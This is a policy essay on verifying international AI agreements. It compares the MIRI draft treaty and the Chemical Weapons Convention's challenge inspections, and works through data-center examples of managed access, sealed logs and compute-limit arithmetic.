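*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings, because few companies can make advanced AI chips and several modest sites might share a training run that none of them could do alone. Inspectors would compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips they find in declared data centers. This method works poorly for chips that have already gone missing. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for a hundred clusters large enough to cause concern.

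The remaining evidence would come from people and from intelligence agencies. A secret cluster needs builders, technicians and researchers, and any of them might talk. Baker expects whistleblower programs and interviews to be ready sooner than new monitoring hardware. Nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. States would also use national technical means, the treaty term for their own satellites and other remote monitoring. If these found a suspicious building, a challenge inspection could settle whether it contained AI chips.

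### Physical access as a substitute for technology

Many of the tools that would make inspections less intrusive don't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* claims that physical access can often substitute for them.

Inspectors might be able to locate future chips roughly without entering the data center. Servers around the world would send signals to each chip, and the delay in each reply would limit how far the chip could be from that server. But the chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Until chips can resist that kind of attack, inspectors can go to the site, count the chips and put up cameras.

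*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that power readings alone could distinguish training from other work if a government was trying to disguise the training. The readings might be more useful if inspectors were temporarily allowed to see the code, so that they could record how much power known workloads draw over time. A company might well prefer one uncomfortable visit of this kind to years of closer supervision.

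But using human inspectors in place of immature technology becomes more intrusive when they have to verify workloads as well as count chips. An inspector standing next to a rack can't see what its chips are calculating. Without a mature workload monitor, someone has to read the logs, the code or the data, which is the access that companies and governments most want to refuse.

This helps to explain why researchers seem to disagree about whether states could verify an agreement now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers many agreements feasible even at short notice, given substantial political will. Harack and colleagues think states can't yet verify rules on data-center computing. They assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that verification has to protect those secrets even where the rules apply to that work.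 So states might be able to verify an agreement today, but only if they were frightened enough to accept very intrusive inspections.

An early agreement would therefore need more intrusion than a later one. Scher and colleagues accept this, saying that chips would probably need to be either continuously monitored on site or switched off until remote tools mature. They think secure monitoring features for chips are two to five years away. Deploying those features in data centers would take longer. Baker estimates that replacing existing chips, if they turn out to be too insecure, would cost $120 billion (four million H100s at $30,000 each). Separate monitoring devices attached to existing chips could be cheaper and quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

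Inspections would be most intrusive under the first agreement, when states trust each other least. Negotiators could ease this problem by writing a later reduction into the facility agreement, the document that sets what inspectors may see and do at a particular site. For instance, inspectors might stay on site continuously until an agreed device had passed a year of joint testing. A government would probably find a temporary intrusion easier to defend at home than a permanent one.

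Inspections would also be less intrusive at dedicated training sites, which hold fewer unrelated secrets. The MIRI draft calls for states to avoid putting AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated computers, much as the 1991 START treaty banned long-range missiles from space-launch sites. Scher and colleagues concede that many data centers now mix AI chips with other chips, and that separating them might be more trouble than monitoring them together. That is a fair objection for existing sites, but companies could still separate the chips in data centers they have yet to build.

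### What the MIRI draft would require

The MIRI draft shows what the intrusive version might look like in treaty language. Inspections would allow states to keep using existing models and to train smaller ones, but the ban on the largest runs would generally stay in place however many inspectors a state admitted. The draft comes closest to exchanging inspections for frontier training in a clause that would permit larger runs, under supervision, for purposes judged safe.

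Each state would have to put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into a declared facility within 120 days. It would also have to hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would monitor the facilities continuously, using any of the methods on the ladder. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the state would have to switch them off.

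Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission in advance. The state would report all the code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that the agreement would create. Its staff would examine them under supervision, either at the data center or through an approved secure system, and nobody could take data or storage devices away. American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present, would then have to approve the run in writing. The agency could ask for copies of the partly trained model during training and for the finished model at the end.

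The approval rule gives inspectors much more power than checking requires. Either inspector could withhold approval or demand changes, and the draft doesn't limit the grounds. China could therefore hold up an American training run that broke no rule, and the United States could do the same to China. A government considering this as a condition for resuming frontier training would want a list of permissible objections and a deadline for raising them. Otherwise, its ability to resume would depend on its rival's goodwill.

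For suspicious sites, the draft borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, with several changes. A state with credible information could request one, and the inspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. Officials from another member state could watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the requesting and the inspected state would approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

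But a challenge inspection requires consensus approval from an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. This makes challenge inspections close to voluntary for the two countries whose cheating would matter most. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own verification efforts through their intelligence agencies. A veto would also arouse suspicion, but a state hiding a cluster would surely rather be suspected than let inspectors find it.

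The draft's confidentiality rules are inconsistent. Challenge inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, and the agency must protect commercial and state secrets. Yet the agency must also give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. If that includes the copies of models it collects during training, both governments would obtain the weights of every model trained under its supervision. Under another article, states get no access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. The draft doesn't specify which rule prevails. France or Japan would have good reason to ask which one does before signing, since their companies' secrets could go to Washington and Beijing without their getting anything in return.

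Harack and colleagues propose a scheme that would show people much less. States would install purpose-built verification hardware in their data centers and set up a separate data center that both sides had checked. Programs there could test the rival's declarations while keeping the code, data and weights hidden. For sensitive military sites, the MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners, which makes the agreement easier to sign but creates an obvious place to cheat. Harack and colleagues try to design checks that states could accept even at secret sites.

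Their scheme would still require considerable access, mostly to equipment. Each side would have to let the other examine the monitoring devices closely enough to rule out hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Baker suggests open designs, joint oversight of manufacturing and taking apart a random sample of the finished devices. This work would have to be finished before states could rely on the devices to decide whether to permit training. A training halt would be a convenient time to install them because many of the chips would be idle, but states would then have to agree on the equipment when they agreed to stop.

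## How managed access works under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules, called managed access, for letting inspectors resolve a suspicion without seeing everything in a building. The inspected state may shield sensitive items, but it must then try to resolve the inspectors' concern by other means. Negotiators chose this compromise because governments wanted to search their rivals' sites without fully opening their own.

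Managed access matters most in a challenge inspection, which every member state has the right to request under Article IX of the treaty (OPCW, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex sets out the procedure (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*).

### Requesting an inspection

A state that suspects another of violating the convention should normally ask for an explanation first. It can ask the other state directly or go through the Executive Council, the 41 member states that oversee the OPCW's work. Either way, the accused state has ten days to answer. Asking first is not compulsory, and it warns a violator to clear away the evidence. But skipping this step may cause offense. At a workshop described in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), 28 experts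 from eight countries worked through an imaginary inspection. They expected many governments to take an inspection request without prior consultation as a "slap in the face."

The request names the state to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an airport), the size and type of the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The requesting state can give the exact location later, which preserves some surprise. The treaty sets no standard of proof. According to Tucker, the evidence can be far from conclusive, and the requesting state need not reveal its sources. This helps protect those sources, because whatever the Council sees is likely to leak. But the inspectors need fairly precise information to look in the right place, so the requesting state may have to tell them more in confidence.

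A state requesting an inspection sends its request to the Executive Council and, at the same time, to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff. If the request contains the required information, preparations begin immediately. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31 of the 41, so a member's absence has the same effect as a vote against stopping it. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote.

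The MIRI draft treaty on AI would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. Under the CWC, an accused country can block an inspection only if 31 other governments vote against it within 12 hours.

The Director-General chooses the team from the OPCW's own trained inspectors. It may not include nationals of the requesting or inspected state. This excludes the most obvious candidates for spying, but not citizens of the two states' allies. The requesting state may also send an observer, who can be one of its own nationals. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal.

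The observer is a weak point in the protection of secrets. Observers do not have the same duty as inspectors to safeguard confidential information, and they may contact the requesting state's embassy throughout the inspection. Tucker describes a British mock inspection in which the person playing the observer arrived with a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined him to a small room, and he then called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information.

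### From arrival to access

The inspected state learns the location of the inspection at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. Most of the other deadlines run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry.

| Hours after arrival | What the inspected state must have done by then |
|---|---|
| 12 | Begun recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | Accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another, with talks at the point of entry finished |
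| 36 | Brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 | Given them access inside it |
| 192 | Allowed a full 84-hour inspection, if access began at hour 108 |

The long gap between hours 36 and 108 leaves time for the inspectors and the inspected state to dispute the perimeter. If they still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the state's version prevails. That version must include the whole area originally requested, so the state can enlarge the search area but not shrink it. A larger area can still help a violator, because it has more places to hide whatever comes out of the suspicious building. The schedule is tighter at most declared sites, where inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and enter after a briefing of no more than three hours.

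At an undeclared site, a state that uses all its time has at least five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. The main safeguard is exit monitoring. The inspected state records the traffic leaving the site until the inspectors reach the perimeter, a procedure the OPCW considered "utterly lacking in credibility," according to Tucker. After that, the inspectors photograph and log the traffic themselves and may check departing vehicles, subject to managed access. They may not search people, private cars or anything entering the site. During one trial inspection, dozens of vehicles left together at a shift change. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and on large trucks carrying drums, so an employee could have driven away with incriminating documents.

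Chemicals are harder to remove without a trace. While they wait, inspectors can sample air, soil and wastewater in a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. But they can still lose the most important evidence during a delay, as happened recently in Syria. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes a visit to a military base near Aleppo, where former weapons experts had reported 75 undeclared cylinders in August 2025. The OPCW and the Syrian authorities postponed the visit for safety reasons. When the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials reported that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had destroyed them. This was not a challenge inspection, and Syria's new government was cooperating, but a government with something to hide would have had more reason to use the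 delay to remove evidence.

### What the inspected state may shield

Paragraphs 38 to 50 of Part X govern access inside the perimeter. The inspected state must provide access, but it negotiates with the inspectors over how much they see in each place. It must allow "the greatest degree of access," taking into account any constitutional limits on searches and interference with property. In the United States, for example, officials would need a warrant if the site's owner refused entry. The inspected state may also take the measures necessary to protect national security.

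If the inspected state gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion in another way. It may not use constitutional limits or national security to conceal a violation. Inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable, avoid collecting unrelated information, and keep none that turns out to be irrelevant.

Paragraph 48 gives examples of the protections a state may use:

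- removing sensitive papers from offices;
- covering sensitive displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
- logging off computer systems and switching off devices that display data;
- limiting sample analysis to the presence or absence of chemicals on the treaty's lists, or of the substances they break down into;
- random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings or rooms to enter;
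- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

A state that covers a machine must still try to show that the machine has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of the cover, or let inspectors look into a closed room from the doorway. At a pilot plant full of new commercial processes, one inspector might walk through while the others wait at the door.

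Limits on sample analysis can be more damaging. In 2002 the OPCW used "blinding" software with five levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, it reported only whether one of the most tightly controlled chemicals was present. The chemist could not see which one it was, how well it matched the reference sample, or whether the machine was working properly. A new chemical weapon that wasn't on the lists would not show up. Tucker's workshop preferred to give the inspectors the full results and let the inspected state watch the analysis.

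Tucker says a state can use these protections only if the inspectors agree, although paragraph 48 describes them as the state's right. In practice, the inspectors can't force their way in and can only report what happened. Their final report, which goes to every member state, has to assess how much access they received and whether it was enough. Before the report goes out, the inspected state can ask for confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons to stay with OPCW staff. The Executive Council then considers whether there was a violation and whether the request for the inspection was abusive. If the request was abusive, the state that made it may have to pay some of the inspection's cost.

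The British government was optimistic after its own trials. John Walker, a Foreign Office official, told the workshop that no building is too sensitive for some form of access if the site prepares carefully. But the trials in Britain and other countries used teams of about ten, far fewer than a large site would require, and a host testing its own procedures has little reason to obstruct the team. The workshop was less confident about managed access in a real dispute, finding that it offers inspectors few benefits, if any, and makes them suspicious when a state relies on it too heavily.

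### A hypothetical chemical plant

The workshop's example was the Chamberlain Facility, a complex in an invented country, the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon. It has about 50 structures on 700 acres, makes agricultural chemicals and light machinery, and has never appeared in a declaration to the OPCW. The United States has three pieces of evidence against it. An American doctor says a worker told her that one of the facility's plants was making "gas warfare agents." Intelligence agencies have intercepted an argument between two managers about missing ingredients, one of which can be used to make nerve agents. Infrared images show unusual activity at night. The United States requests an inspection on a Monday morning, and the Executive Council doesn't have the votes to stop it.

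Four inspectors and the American observer arrive at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, but the other 26 inspectors have to wait until the next day for seats on commercial flights. At hour 16, Erehwon proposes a larger perimeter. It then keeps the first four inspectors at the airport until their colleagues have arrived and its officials have examined all the equipment. The two sides agree on the perimeter at hour 28, four hours after the talks should have ended, and the team reaches the site at hour 33, three hours before the deadline. After the briefing, Erehwon announces that it will not open the site until hour 108, so the inspectors spend three days watching the gates.

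Once inside, the inspectors find that the workers have orders to stay at home. Only the manager is there, and the keys to several buildings are hard to find. At the research laboratory, officials cite confidential government work and allow access to five of the 15 rooms, chosen at random by number, all of which are empty. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area and asks to see it. The officials refuse because it wasn't among the five.

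They also refuse to let the team sample what appear to be drums of chemical waste. They offer samples of water from the waste-treatment plant instead, with the results blinded. The inspectors find no banned chemicals, but several ambiguities remain when their 84 hours run out. Erehwon's deputy foreign minister calls the request abusive and demands that the United States pay for lost profits and bad publicity.

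Erehwon met the deadlines for transport and access, but it is much less clear that it made every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion. The treatment plant also handles waste from other factories, so inspectors could learn little about particular drums from its water. If one of the 15 laboratory rooms had been used to make weapons, a random choice of five would have missed it two times out of three. Random selection suits a row of similar storage bunkers better than a laboratory in which one room may differ from the rest. Several participants thought the inspectors should have walked past all the rooms with the doors open before choosing five to examine closely.

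### Why states have not used the power

No state is publicly known to have ever requested a challenge inspection under the treaty. Tucker recorded no requests by August 2002. In 2020, Greengarden called such a request "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. As of 2026, the latest serious allegations, against Sudan, had led only to requests for clarification. A first inspection would attract so much attention that it is unlikely to have passed unnoticed.

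Routine inspections, by contrast, are common. The OPCW planned 200 at industrial sites in each of 2024 and 2025, down from the normal 241 a year, and 130 of each year's 200 were for plants that make general organic chemicals rather than those on the treaty's lists. These figures are good evidence that companies can tolerate inspectors at declared sites, often under rules agreed in advance, but weak evidence about a surprise visit after an accusation. Tucker's workshop found that some of the best briefings came from chemical companies during routine inspections, and some of the worst from American military sites during challenge-inspection exercises, when the hosts tended to reveal as little as possible.

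States have often accused one another of violating the treaty. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection. In 2018 the American ambassador accused Iran of failing to declare a plant for filling aerial bombs, according to Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018). In February 2026 five European governments announced their finding that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs. The OPCW circulated their letter and Russia's replies.

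Tucker gives several reasons for governments not to request an inspection. A request may expose intelligence sources or provoke a retaliatory inspection. It may also fail to prove anything, since a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building full of chemical munitions. Refusing access would do less political damage than letting them find the weapons. Inspectors could realistically expect to find at most a "whiff of cordite," meaning suspicious records or discrepancies, and the accused state could present an inconclusive report as an acquittal.

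Governments also have milder options than challenge inspections. At Ukraine's invitation, the OPCW has made technical assistance visits and identified a riot-control agent in battlefield samples. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) notes that Ukraine wanted help identifying the chemicals, not an investigation into their alleged use. In Syria, the OPCW has separate mandates to investigate attacks and check the country's declarations. Challenge inspections therefore go unused partly because governments prefer other procedures.

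That explanation works less well for Sudan. In 2025 the United States concluded that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, and imposed sanctions. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026), the United States asked Sudan in March to declare any production facilities and chemical munitions. By July the American delegation was demanding immediate, unrestricted access for inspectors, as The National reported in *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). The delegation also rejected Sudan's own inquiry as a substitute. Yet the United States could already request an inspection that Sudan would be obliged to permit.

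The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026) quoted a former senior OPCW official, Gareth Williams, as saying that the organisation needs a mandate from its members. The Director-General had likewise told the Council in March that OPCW staff had no authority to act on their own initiative. In late November, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior said that her staff had still received no detailed information about the allegations, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026).

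In *Aucune preuve documentée à l'appui des accusations contre le pays* (2026), Sudan's state news agency, SUNA, presents this lack of information as undercutting the accusations. Sudan's national committee had already reported finding no evidence at the locations it examined. The government also says it invited American experts to investigate and got no answer, according to Flatoff's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (2026). A challenge inspection would test both Washington's evidence and Khartoum's claim to be open, but without one, each government can keep repeating its position.

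Challenge inspections may work without anyone requesting them. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, argued in 2002 that they were a deterrent as well as a way to establish facts. A government planning a secret weapons plant can't be sure that its rivals will never ask to see it, and if deterrence succeeded, there would be no inspections to count. After decades of disuse, though, violators may no longer worry about being inspected. Some officials already feared in 2002 that the power would lose its credibility unless a state used it soon, and the workshop participants agreed that a first request was long overdue.

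Syria is strong evidence for the second view. It joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW later identified its armed forces as responsible for several chemical attacks. Its former government also repeatedly tried to mislead inspectors about the size of its program, which the OPCW now thinks may have involved more than 100 locations. The possibility of a challenge inspection didn't prevent any of this. It may still restrain governments that care more about their reputations, but nobody can measure how many there are.

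Part of the weakness is that a state that refuses inspectors under the CWC faces a critical report and a debate in the Executive Council, which may or may not lead to penalties. Losing permission to train AI models would be a much stronger deterrent, but only if governments were willing to request inspections, and they would have the same worries about exposing sources, inviting retaliation and finding nothing. If each side routinely used an annual quota of short-notice visits, a request would seem less like an accusation.

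## Adapting a challenge inspection to a data center

Most steps of a chemical weapons challenge inspection, from settling the perimeter to writing the report, would work for a data center's building and chips. They would work much less well for the computation, which is what the inspectors would be there to check.

### Perimeter, exits and briefing

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex*, the perimeter has to run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. This rule is easy to apply to a data center, but the cluster inside may be harder to enclose, because cables can join it to another building used for the same training run. Inspectors would therefore need a second perimeter, drawn on the network diagram. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a usable definition, which counts chips as one cluster if they are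 in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if the chips are networked to work on a task together. A request to inspect one building could then cover the others in its cluster, though any in another country would require a separate request.

Monitoring departing vehicles is still worthwhile, because removing a thousand AI chips would mean driving away about 125 eight-chip servers. But a model can be copied out over a network connection. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Stored at one byte each, they would take about two minutes to send over a 25-gigabit-per-second connection. Staff could also carry the weights out on a storage drive, since inspectors are not allowed to search them as they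 leave.

Cutting the cables during an inspection would cut off the site's customers, and exit monitoring must not unreasonably hamper normal operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using strong security to keep a model's weights from leaving a data center, and then monitoring the site closely. A meter on the cables could record how much data left and when, without reading it, but two minutes of copying might go unnoticed in a busy site's ordinary traffic. Inspectors should assume that a forbidden model has already left the site, and look for evidence of the chip time used to train it.

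The briefing used at chemical sites would need only additions. Staff there provide a scale map, point out what they consider sensitive, and explain which people and records are available. Data center staff would also provide the network diagram, a list of recent computing jobs and a hardware inventory. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, models such an inventory on the lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA. It would cover chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling, and the inspectorate would keep it confidential. She rates the idea as hard to achieve because no central body yet exists to demand the lists, but an inspection agreement would create one. Inspectors could also compare the building's measurements with the map to look for the hidden rooms that Baker warns about.

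### When the computers are the evidence

The computers at a chemical plant may hold trade secrets, but nobody suspects them of being the weapon, so the rules let a state cover them and log them off. A government that applied those rules literally to a data center could show inspectors only dark screens and covered racks. The treaty suggests lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway, but neither would show what the chips had been used for.

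Sampling fails too. Chemicals leave residues in soil and wastewater, whereas a finished computation leaves mainly records, which the operator can alter or delete. The electricity company keeps its own records, but they are crude. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and data centers, reports that AI sites typically draw 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At a site with 100,000 chips, the gap between 60% and 80% corresponds to roughly 20,000 chips. Inspectors couldn't tell from the electricity bill whether a change in power use reflected legitimate downtime or prohibited work on those chips.

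*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and distinguishes checks that catch forbidden work while it runs from audits that catch a false declaration afterwards. A challenge inspection will usually be an audit, because inspectors arrive after the suspicious activity. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work, which is one of the few ways to audit a computation that has already finished. Inspectors also need a trustworthy record from before the accusation, so someone has to install the recording equipment in advance.

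### What a cluster can do in 108 hours

The chemical treaty lets a state keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. If the site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity, the cluster can do

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 388,800 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

while the inspectors wait. GPT-4 was the first model to need more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and Epoch estimates its total at roughly 2 × 10²⁵.

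The assumed chip speed is close to that of an H100. The calculation also assumes that all the chips can work on one run, that the software is ready, and that nothing interrupts the work. Real runs have interruptions, so 40% utilization may be optimistic. But Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization and less precise, faster arithmetic, which gives about 10¹⁵ useful operations per chip per second. At that rate, 100,000 chips would perform 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations in the same 108 hours. The largest sites have far more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI projected that xAI's Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. At 40% utilization, a cluster of that size would match GPT-4's training in about ten hours.

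A current frontier run takes much more computation than GPT-4, a 2023 model, so a state probably couldn't start and finish one while inspectors waited at the gate. But it could finish a run that was nearly done, or give an existing model substantial further training. The MIRI draft separately limits such further training to 10²³ operations, which the 100,000 chips would exceed in 42 minutes.

Shorter notice helps, but not enough. The MIRI draft requires that inspectors be admitted within 24 hours, in which 100,000 chips could perform 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If an agreement set its limit at 10²⁵ operations, notice would have to be under 69 hours to stop 100,000 chips from reaching it, and under about five hours to stop 1.4 million. Notice would have to keep getting shorter as data centers grow. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven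 months since August 2024. Even a few hours' notice would also give an operator time to delete logs, which takes only minutes.

Time matters less for a small hidden cluster. A thousand chips could do only 1.6 × 10²³ operations in 108 hours, and the chips themselves would be evidence if inspectors started watching the gates early enough. Challenge inspections therefore suit undeclared buildings better than big declared sites, which need permanent monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. A short-notice visit to a monitored site would mainly check that nobody had tampered with the monitors.

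Delay after the inspection also matters. Under the chemical rules, the team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base, and the inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection. In 20 days the 100,000 chips could do more than three times the computation used to train GPT-4. Stopping all training at a suspected site until the report arrives would let any government interrupt a rival's run just by accusing it. A better rule would let permitted training continue while the company stored regular snapshots of the weights under seal. Permission would lapse at once if the preliminary report was unfavorable.

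### Rules for shielding a computation

A data-center version of managed access has to protect the content of the work while exposing its quantity. The rules might look like this:

| The state may shield | It must offer instead |
|---|---|
| Weights, code and training data | A re-run of randomly chosen samples on site, on machines both sides trust, with only a match or mismatch reported |
| Customers' questions and the model's replies | Totals, and proof that a sample of replies came from the declared model |
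| The names and purposes of military jobs | A sealed log showing which chips worked and when |
| Unrelated computers, papers and screens | A view from the doorway, and evidence that the room contains no AI chips |
| The detailed design of the cluster | A physical check of which groups of chips have fast connections |

The state could not shield the number of chips, their serial numbers, the hours each one ran, the power readings, the cables leaving each hall, or the monitoring devices and their seals. These reveal some information, such as how much computing a military unit has. A government that can't accept that disclosure shouldn't put the unit's chips in a site it has offered for inspection.

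Equipment that both sides have examined would keep a sealed log of which chips are busy. Every hour it would send the inspectorate a short digital fingerprint of the log, while the log itself stayed on site. In a dispute, the state would open the part that covers the period in question, and the inspectors would compare it with the fingerprints. Any change made to the log after its fingerprint was sent would produce a mismatch. The fingerprints can't prove that the log was accurate to begin with, so inspectors would still check it against the power readings.

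For the commercial replies, Anthropic and several partners have built a prototype, FlashProve, that produces cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. It uses about 72 times as much computation as ordinary operation, Help Net Security reports. If inspectors asked for proof of one reply in 10,000, chosen at random, the extra computation would be under 1%. But the proof doesn't show what the chips did between replies, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the program matches the mathematical description exactly.

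Random selection, which worked poorly in Tucker's imaginary laboratory, works better here because a data hall contains thousands of nearly identical servers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests letting inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitors. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 12,500 eight-chip servers. If the state had tampered with 1% of them, a random sample of 300, fewer than 3% of the total, would include at least one altered server about 95% of the time.

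States also need a reason to offer good substitutes. The simplest way to give them one is to count any chip time they can't or won't explain as training. Governments may dislike that this puts the burden of proof on the accused state, but it lets them choose between explaining chip time and having it counted. A military unit could keep its work entirely secret as long as its chips couldn't have exceeded the limit by themselves.

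### A site with two halls

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations without permission. The United States has declared a site with 80,000 chips in a commercial hall, used to answer users' questions, and 20,000 in a military hall. Chinese satellites show the site giving off as much heat at night as by day, when its mostly American users should be busier. China requests an inspection covering the past 30 days. In this hypothetical case, the inspectors use the MIRI draft's higher assumption for chip speed.

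The inspectorate already holds log fingerprints for both halls. When the request arrives, it takes another, and the site's staff may not delete anything after that. Inspectors from other countries reach the gate within a day and start recording vehicles. At the briefing, officials hand over the map, the network diagram and the inventory, and mark the military hall as sensitive.

In the commercial hall, the team chooses 300 of the 10,000 servers and finds their monitors intact. The cables divide the chips into small groups with slow connections between them, as the company had declared. The logs account for 97% of the chips' time. They include a large overnight job for business customers, which explains the heat. The team re-runs samples of that job, and the results match. The unexplained 3% comes to 1.7 million chip-hours, enough for about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

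The officers in the military hall won't say what their computers are doing. Under the chemical weapons rules, they might log off the machines, let the inspectors look in from the door, and claim to have complied. The inspectors would know that the hall held 20,000 chips, which could have done about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, five times the limit.

Under the data-center rules, the officers may cover the screens and labels but have to show the cables. One inspector traces them and finds 19,000 chips in small groups linked by slow connections. The other 1,000 share fast connections. If those 1,000 had trained continuously for all 30 days, they would have performed less than 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding the commercial hall's unexplained hours brings the total to about 9 × 10²⁴, just inside the limit. The inspectors have cleared the hall for that month without learning what the military was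 computing.

The inspectors can't clear the data center beyond the one month that the request covered, because the 1,000 chips could reach the limit in about four months. The report records this and recommends either a meter on those chips or slower cables between them. The Americans choose the slower cables.

This inspection went well partly because the monitors were already in place and the officers cooperated. It also depended on slow cables preventing a large training run. If fast connections had linked the whole military hall, the inspectors would have needed its sealed logs and probably re-runs of some military work. The officers might have chosen to lose the site's permission to train rather than allow this.

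### Anomalies instead of accusations

In this example China was willing to accuse the United States, but no government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty. An AI agreement that relies on accusations might therefore go a long time without a challenge inspection. Under a proposal published by Uppsala University in June 2026, unusual computing activity would trigger inspections automatically. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that challenge inspections tend to go unused when the violator has a powerful patron, so verification can't depend on a state's willingness to accuse.

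One proposal is a monitoring network that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit sites when the data looked unusual or a state asked, and would routinely visit the most important ones. The proposal came out of a two-day research event in April, where its authors examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. This supports the monitoring network, but the authors cite no treaty with an automatic trigger for inspections. Bilateral treaties in their data used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone might look quite different.

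An automatic trigger would remove several reasons for not requesting an inspection. No government would have to expose its sources or invite a retaliatory request, and the inspected state could treat the visit as routine. But many anomalies would be harmless. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a chip's power use with recordings of its declared work. When the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It could detect undeclared work but could not determine whether that work was training.

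Even a much better monitor would cause many needless visits. Epoch tracks 99 AI data centers. If each had one reading a day and one in a thousand was a false alarm (an invented rate), inspectors would face about 36 false alarms a year. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt each government could tolerate. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. A government that bargains over the number of inspections is unlikely to let a computer decide it. If it did agree, it would probably insist on a threshold so high that it rarely triggered an inspection,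 or keep the right to withhold the voluntary readings.

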